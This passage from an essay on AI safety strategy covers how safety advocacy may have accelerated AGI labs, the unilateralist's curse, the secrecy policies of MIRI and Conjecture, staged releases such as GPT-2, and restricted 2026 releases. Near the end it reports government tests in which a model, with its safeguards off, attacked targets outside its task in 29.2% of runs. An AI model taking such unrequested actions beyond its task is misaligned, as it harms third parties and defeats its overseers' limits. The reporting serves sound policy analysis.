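| 2 years | 4,500 | +500 |
| 4 years | 4,000 | 0 |
| 6 years | 3,500 | −500 |

The essays do harm, by this measure, if the founder brings AGI forward by more than four years. In general, if *S* people already work on safety, AGI is *T* years away and the essays add *n* researchers, the break-even point is

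*y* = *T* × *n*/(*S* + *n*).

The number of recruits matters less than assumptions about the founder. If the essays added 45 researchers instead of 50, the break-even point would fall by only about four months, whereas people who disagree about the founder can easily differ by several years. A careful survey could therefore count the recruits almost exactly and still not show whether the answer is positive or negative.

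The result also depends on whether the essays led the founder to start the laboratory, which is assumed here to bring AGI forward by six years. If the founder would have started it anyway, AGI arrives in 14 years with or without the essays, and they add 700 person-years. If the founder would not have started it without them, they reduce the total by 500. The essays therefore do good on average if the chance that they made the difference is below about 58%. If the laboratory also creates 25 safety jobs for people who would not otherwise have worked on safety, the essays break even when it brings AGI forward by about five and a half years, rather than four.

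The same 50 recruits would offset much less in a larger field, only about 11 months of acceleration if 1,000 people were already working on safety. Cottier estimates GPT-3's effect on its rivals at six months, well below four years, but that estimate covers one model and one kind of research, and founding OpenAI led to much more than GPT-3.

Counting person-years also leaves out the main benefit that the founders claim, which is that a careful founder makes AGI less likely to go wrong. That benefit, if real, could be worth more than thousands of person-years of outside research, but the loss could be just as large if the founder's rivals become less careful to keep up.

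### Evidence that could decide

People dispute whether AGI laboratories would have started later without the safety community, and whether the people who started them would have been more reckless. Both could be true, in which case the community made AI development faster and somewhat more careful.

DeepMind's fundraising papers from 2010 and 2011 would help show how much SIAI's Summit mattered to the company's founding. If another investor was ready to fund DeepMind within months, the Summit changed little, but if everyone else had refused, it may have decided whether the company existed. Musk's lawsuit has made many of OpenAI's early emails public, and they contain a good deal about beating Google. Messages from before Altman and Musk read Bostrom would be more useful, because they would show whether either man was already planning an AI lab.

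Other companies' behaviour gives a rough idea of what would have happened anyway. Google started its Brain team in 2011 and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, and neither needed SIAI to do so. Both hired excellent researchers, but neither organised itself around building AGI in those years. Google invented the transformer and then let OpenAI overtake it. This suggests rich companies would have kept improving AI without the believers, but would have aimed at AGI later.

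The Future of Life Institute's safety grades for summer 2025 allow a partial comparison of how reckless the companies are. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Meta got a D and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu each got an F. Defenders of the safety-minded founders would predict this order, although the institute is itself part of the safety movement and Tallinn co-founded it. But xAI, which Musk founded nine years after recommending Bostrom's book, also got a D.

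## Who decides what to publicise: rules and how they have worked

An AI group needs nobody's approval to publish a result, so if ten groups have the same dangerous finding and nine keep it secret, the tenth can still publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, assuming that every group wants what is best for everyone. The groups make honest mistakes in different directions, and the one that most overestimates the benefits of publishing decides for all of them.

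Suppose that publishing a finding would do more harm than good, and that each of *n* groups has a chance *p* of wrongly believing the opposite. They all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that somebody publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 10%, a single group publishes by mistake 10% of the time. The chance that at least one group does so is 41% with five groups and 65% with ten.

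*p* depends on how harmful publication would be and how badly people misjudge that harm. Bostrom and colleagues suppose that each group's estimate is the true value of publishing plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each group has about a 16% chance of thinking that publication would do good, and with four groups there is about a 50% chance that at least one publishes. If the true value is −3, each group makes this mistake about once in 740 cases. So the curse matters most when the harm is no larger than people's usual errors in judging it. People who have thought about AI publicity for years still disagree about whether it does good or harm, so their errors are probably large.

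The formula also assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Laboratories that read the same papers and hire from the same universities will often make the same mistakes, so each extra laboratory adds less to the risk. If they always agreed, the risk would stay at 10% however many laboratories there were.

In one historical example, the publicity had a public-spirited motive. In the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought secrecy was letting a small elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether the staff were wrong.

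### Remedies and the cost of conformity

The groups may not be able to solve this by sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They may not know who else has the finding, and telling the others about it may be the disclosure they are worried about. They may also still disagree after a full discussion.

A group that cannot consult the others can correct its own judgement instead. The winner of an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth, so a sensible bidder bids less than their own estimate. Similarly, a group that wants to publish should ask what it would believe if every other group had considered publishing and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each group should be when good and bad findings are equally common. With two groups, each should publish only if it estimates the value of publishing at more than 0.54. With four, the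 estimate should be more than 1.

With this caution, the chance that any of four groups publishes the finding with a true value of −1 falls from about 50% to 9%. The caution also suppresses some useful work. A finding with a true value of 0.2 would be published only 61% of the time, compared with 97% if the groups trusted their first estimates.

Groups can also keep their opinions but let someone else decide, for example by obeying a law or holding a majority vote. If five groups each have a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of them will be wrong less than 1% of the time. When a vote is impractical, a group can try to imagine how one would turn out. American microbiologists did something similar in mid-1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until attendees at a February 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming it.

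Deciding who should vote is difficult. If only those able to act can vote, people who thought the project too dangerous to prepare for have no say. In AI, this would mean asking the companies that train the largest models and leaving out everyone who refused to build them. But a vote among everyone affected would be hard to hold without revealing the secret.

Deferring to the majority would also have stopped some people whom many now admire. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought leaking them would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others. They also think scholars in past centuries were too deferential, so the unilateralist's curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Science now rewards people for being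 original and first, which gives them less reason to defer.

The principle could also have silenced SIAI. Most AI researchers dismissed its fears in its early years, so an imagined vote among them might have gone against Yudkowsky publicising the danger. Another limit is that the remedies are meant for people who agree on the goal. A company that profits from a demonstration has a reason to go ahead even if it correctly judges that the public would be better off without the demonstration.

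### MIRI's closed research

SIAI's wariness in 2011 became a formal rule after the institute was renamed MIRI. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, executive director Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results inside MIRI unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

The research was meant to replace the usual way of training AI with something people could understand and direct more easily. Soares did not know whether it would help other developers build AI faster. He thought it might be like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but makes nothing faster, in which case publishing it would be harmless. But it could also be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a picture by itself but was central to inventing programs that can. It might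 take years to find out which.

He also had a psychological reason. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided some lines of thought for fear of where the ideas might lead if they became public. They said they thought more freely on retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues and worry about its dangers only if someone wanted to publish it.

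MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism and show donors what their money was paying for. Soares thought early results were too confused to be of much use to outsiders anyway, and he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's work overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the secret project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Some of the staff were leaving. Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He did not blame secrecy, and most attempts to rebuild a field from its foundations probably fail, so the failure is weak evidence on whether the policy slowed the work. But outsiders could not examine the failure, and another group could spend years on the same idea without knowing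 that MIRI had tried it.

The expected difficulty with donors does not seem to have been serious. MIRI received more than $6 million in 2020 and skipped its usual winter fundraiser. Well over half of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and a large funder can ask questions in private that a small donor cannot. The policy also had exceptions. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, kept his own work public by default, and MIRI published some of its mathematics while warning that this was not representative of its research overall.

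In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to influence other researchers or build up the field. By 2024 MIRI had almost reversed that position. It had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, but thought the discussion after ChatGPT's release had made government action more likely. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as its new top priority. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

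MIRI did not have to publish its old research to do this, since a group can campaign about a danger while keeping its technical ideas private. Its campaign depends more on persuading governments than on new discoveries. Supporters welcomed the change, but one reader thought it would probably do harm, because MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical work. Another asked why MIRI published its main views on LessWrong instead of in academic journals. The reply was that journals take far longer and that forum posts reach decision-makers surprisingly often.

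### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

MIRI explained why it kept secrets but said little about how. Conjecture, a London company whose founders included members of EleutherAI, published detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). It wanted other organisations to hold it to these rules and perhaps adopt them.

Conjecture's rules apply to information that could bring AGI sooner. Staff mark each project as secret, private or public. They may discuss a secret project only with people named on a written list, and a private one only with particular groups, such as another safety organisation. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI's capabilities starts as secret. Staff may not leak code or ideas for training networks faster, or reveal that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a faster technique that someone else has already published. This last rule is aimed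 at an attention hazard, the risk of drawing attention to a technique that is already public.

Conjecture explained why it shares secrets with few people using a calculation of the same form as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%. Telling five people instead would raise it to 77%. Under Conjecture's rules, anyone who leaks deliberately, including a senior manager, loses their job immediately.

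Conjecture's rules allow a private project to be published only if everyone working on it agrees and trusted outsiders then strongly support it. This prevents one reckless member from publishing alone, but it also lets one overly cautious member block a harmless project, which Bostrom and colleagues regard as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each of five members independently has a 10% chance of objecting by mistake, they will block a harmless project 41% of the time. Conjecture was willing to accept such mistakes because it thought a leak could be catastrophic.

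The policy covers who may know a secret in much more detail than how to recognise a dangerous idea. Staff had to consult Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, about hazards, and he also decided whether a leak had been deliberate. If someone accused him, his deputy would decide. The outsiders Conjecture considered consulting included Yudkowsky and Christiano. They disagree about a lot, but both had worked on AI safety for years, and people from one small field may share mistakes that a wider group would catch.

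Secrecy was also hard on the staff. Many were young immigrants who socialised mainly with their colleagues, and they could no longer talk freely about their work. Conjecture recognised that a lonely or frightened employee was more likely to leak. It considered giving secret projects an emotional supporter who would know only roughly what the work involved, but did not promise one. Its written advice warned staff not to boast to romantic partners.

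Conjecture does not seem to have reported how well the policy worked. Even an honest report could have missed leaks that the company never heard about. Between organisations, Conjecture relied mostly on the threat to a leaker's reputation, which it thought was enough because the field was small. That threat is probably weaker now that thousands of people pass through safety courses and fellowships.

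### Keeping ideas among trusted researchers

Some people wanted the whole field to be this careful. They proposed that researchers share technical ideas about AI only in private with trusted colleagues, and use public forums to teach good reasoning or persuade developers to stop. Like SIAI in 2011, they feared helping developers. They wanted researchers to ask whether an idea helps safety more than capability, and not to assume that an idea is safe to publish because it is already partly known.

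The proposal's supporters admitted that researchers had no private network for sharing such ideas, so the advice to anyone without trusted colleagues was to keep quiet or think about something else. The proposal might suit an established researcher, who already knows whom to ask, but a student with a promising idea would have no way to find out that it was wrong, and nobody would have a reason to trust the student.

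Critics of secrecy thought its supporters greatly overestimated how useful a stray idea is to an AI company. Companies already have far more ideas than they can test, but they lack evidence about which ones work. Many clever suggestions in deep learning turned out to be useless, or worked for reasons nobody had expected. Someone too frightened to test an idea never discovers this and may go on believing it is dangerous. The critics also worried that people who are afraid to speak will become afraid to think. MIRI had noticed something similar among its own staff, but it thought the remedy was private discussion, while these critics wanted more open discussion.

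The critics' reasoning supports different rules for untested ideas and tested results. A company probably learns very little from an untested suggestion in a forum post, but an experiment showing that a new method trains models twice as fast could save it months. Under the proposal, people would treat both with much the same suspicion.

### When disclosure helps the defenders

People who publish hazardous research often say that defenders need to know about a threat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine when this is true by comparing how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people trying to stop them.

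Publication helps attackers only if they can use the information and would not otherwise have had it. Attackers of middling ability therefore gain the most, since the weakest cannot apply the information and the strongest could discover it themselves. Publishing an original insight helps experts who had nearly reached it, while code helps people with less skill and trained weights help anyone who cannot afford to train a model.

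The same reasoning applies to rival developers, although Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse. Google and DeepMind, for example, had the resources to build a model like GPT-3 but no reason to do so.

Defenders benefit if the publication tells them something new and they can do something about it. Software companies often can, because they may be able to repair a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. This is why security researchers usually warn the company first and publish later. Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

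Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often as hard to fix as the problem with the locks, or harder. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. Nobody can send out a repair that stops people from recognising each other by voice, and software that checked every call would have to listen to innocent conversations too. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so a publication could make misuse worse and still be worthwhile.

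They also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They say a researcher should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good test for a shared rule, but less helpful to a single laboratory that knows its rivals will not follow the rule.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version to gain time, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and called the process "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

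OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security when it withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, and many of the objections came from that field too. In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the model to show that withholding it was futile. Gokaslan pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. But they wait so that a company can repair the flaw, and OpenAI had no equivalent repair to wait for.

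Researchers at the University of Washington took the opposite approach with Grover, a model they designed to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They published the code immediately, gave the larger model's weights to researchers who asked, and released the weights to everyone some months later. Grover could detect the kind of articles it wrote. But when the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch unless the detector was trained on many new examples. An attacker with the detector could filter articles in the same way.

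In November 2019 OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. This could mean that the staged release worked, or that the model was never very dangerous. The release kept the full model from capable outsiders for about six months, until the students made their copy, which less skilled people could have downloaded from August. OpenAI gained some time to study misuse and gave up little in return, because GPT-2 was not yet a product.

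Some of the critics objected more to the publicity. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a dishonest way to attract attention. OpenAI's announcement that it was afraid to release the model drew far more journalists to the research than an ordinary technical paper would have.

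### Separating publication from promotion

Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that laboratories treat what to release, when to release it and who should receive it as separate decisions. Researchers already make such choices for commercial and practical reasons. They often leave out code or data, and they do not run a media campaign for every paper. A laboratory could therefore publish a result for other scientists without publicising it more widely.

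When OpenAI quietly published the GPT-3 paper, the public took little notice for weeks. But researchers at rival laboratories read technical papers as part of their job, so quiet publication hides a result mainly from everyone else. It may prevent a rush of investors and start-ups, but it also means that the companies best able to use a result hear about it before the voters and officials who might want to regulate it. Kokotajlo hoped to achieve the opposite by showing the public what AI can do.

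Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of launching it. The company later said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrations even when it kept the method secret. But it had published a paper in April 2022 on training a helpful chatbot with human ratings, so other researchers could learn much of the method even though the public did not see the product.

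OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. If Claude had come out in the summer of 2022 and impressed people as much as ChatGPT did, which nobody can know, Google's "code red" might have come several months earlier. This is some of the best evidence that a laboratory can gain time by not demonstrating its work. But the delay lasted only until a less cautious rival released its own chatbot, and Anthropic lost the chance to be first with a popular one.

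### Announcing a model and holding it back

In 2026 the leading laboratories restricted access to models while publicising how powerful those models were. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis supports Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview more strongly than it supports GPT-2's staged release. A software company with early access to a model this skilled at hacking can find and fix flaws in its own products before attackers have anything similar. However, GPT-5.5's quick success left companies less time for these repairs than Anthropic had expected.

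OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities instead of the whole model. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Two days later it began giving organisations access, with ChatGPT's paying subscribers to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

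Astra's restrictions therefore depend on the model refusing dangerous requests and on software that blocks them. AISI tested an early version with that software switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for, against targets outside the task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs. These results show how much could go wrong if the safeguards failed, but not how the public version behaves.

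Restricting access to a model makes it harder to misuse but can also advertise its power, especially since the company gives up revenue by keeping customers from its best product. But rivals don't get the weights and can't easily train their own models on the model's answers.

An announced restriction reduces misuse and denies rivals some technical help compared with an unrestricted launch, but it creates more publicity than silence would. Silence about Mythos Preview, however, would have kept software companies from preparing for it and left officials to discover the danger themselves. A developer could tell both groups privately, but this is difficult when dozens of companies need to know, because by Conjecture's arithmetic somebody would probably soon talk.

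OpenAI went further in October 2026 by publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many of them include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the manuscripts include a new result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers. OpenAI warned that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

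The manuscripts are an unusually useful demonstration because mathematicians can check and build on them without trusting OpenAI. The proofs don't explain how the company built the model, so they give rivals little direct help, but they do show that such a model is possible. Other companies might also train models on the checked proofs, although 722 manuscripts would be a tiny fraction of a modern training set. OpenAI published the successes without reporting how often the model failed or how much computing power each attempt needed. It could have reported these figures without releasing the model, and the public would have learned more about the model's ability from them than from another hundred theorems.

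### Whether strict rules drive work underground

A rule against publishing does not stop anyone from doing the research, so a common objection to strict rules is that researchers will carry on in secret and outsiders will know less about the danger. Researchers whose colleagues would condemn a risky experiment may stop mentioning such experiments. Cautious groups would follow the rules and lose influence, while the least cautious ones would continue.

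The American pause in DNA research suggests that limits on research do not inevitably drive it underground. The pause lasted for a short, definite period and ended with conditions for resuming work. The researchers mostly knew each other and accepted that the risk was real. AI companies have much more money at stake, and many of their employees reject the argument for restraint. Nobody seems to have measured whether publication norms have driven AI research underground, and secret work would be hard to count.

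Commercial secrecy causes some of the same problems even without a strict norm. Companies that publish less about their models can say they are being careful when they are mainly protecting a lead. Whittlestone and Ovadya therefore want recognised institutions to oversee these decisions, so that a company cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse for withholding its advances. They also suggest assessing risks before a project starts, as ethics boards do for experiments on people. This would affect what researchers build as well as what they publicise, although it is hard to foresee every use of a general-purpose AI system.

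### Who pays for secrecy

When a laboratory keeps a project secret, outside critics cannot object to it while it is still easy to change. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that openness lets people see what laboratories are working on and hold them accountable. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that less openness can concentrate control over AI in a few rich companies and countries.

Secrecy harms junior researchers in a different way. Soares already had a reputation, so he could describe a secret project and ask donors to trust him, but someone who spends their first two years on that project leaves with little to show another employer. They also miss outside criticism, which a beginner probably needs more than an expert does. An organisation can reduce these harms by giving newcomers some public work alongside the secret work, as Conjecture considered doing to protect its staff from isolation. This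 would do very little harm compared with publishing everything.

Secrecy makes regulators' work harder if companies withhold information from them as well as from the public. AISI was able to test Astra without its safeguards before the model's public release, so a government can learn about a dangerous ability before it becomes public. But the British government's list of AI plans in September 2026 contained no bill on the most advanced models, which suggests that AISI still depended largely on companies' cooperation. If a company refused to cooperate, officials might have only its own account of what its model can do, with no way to check what it had left out.
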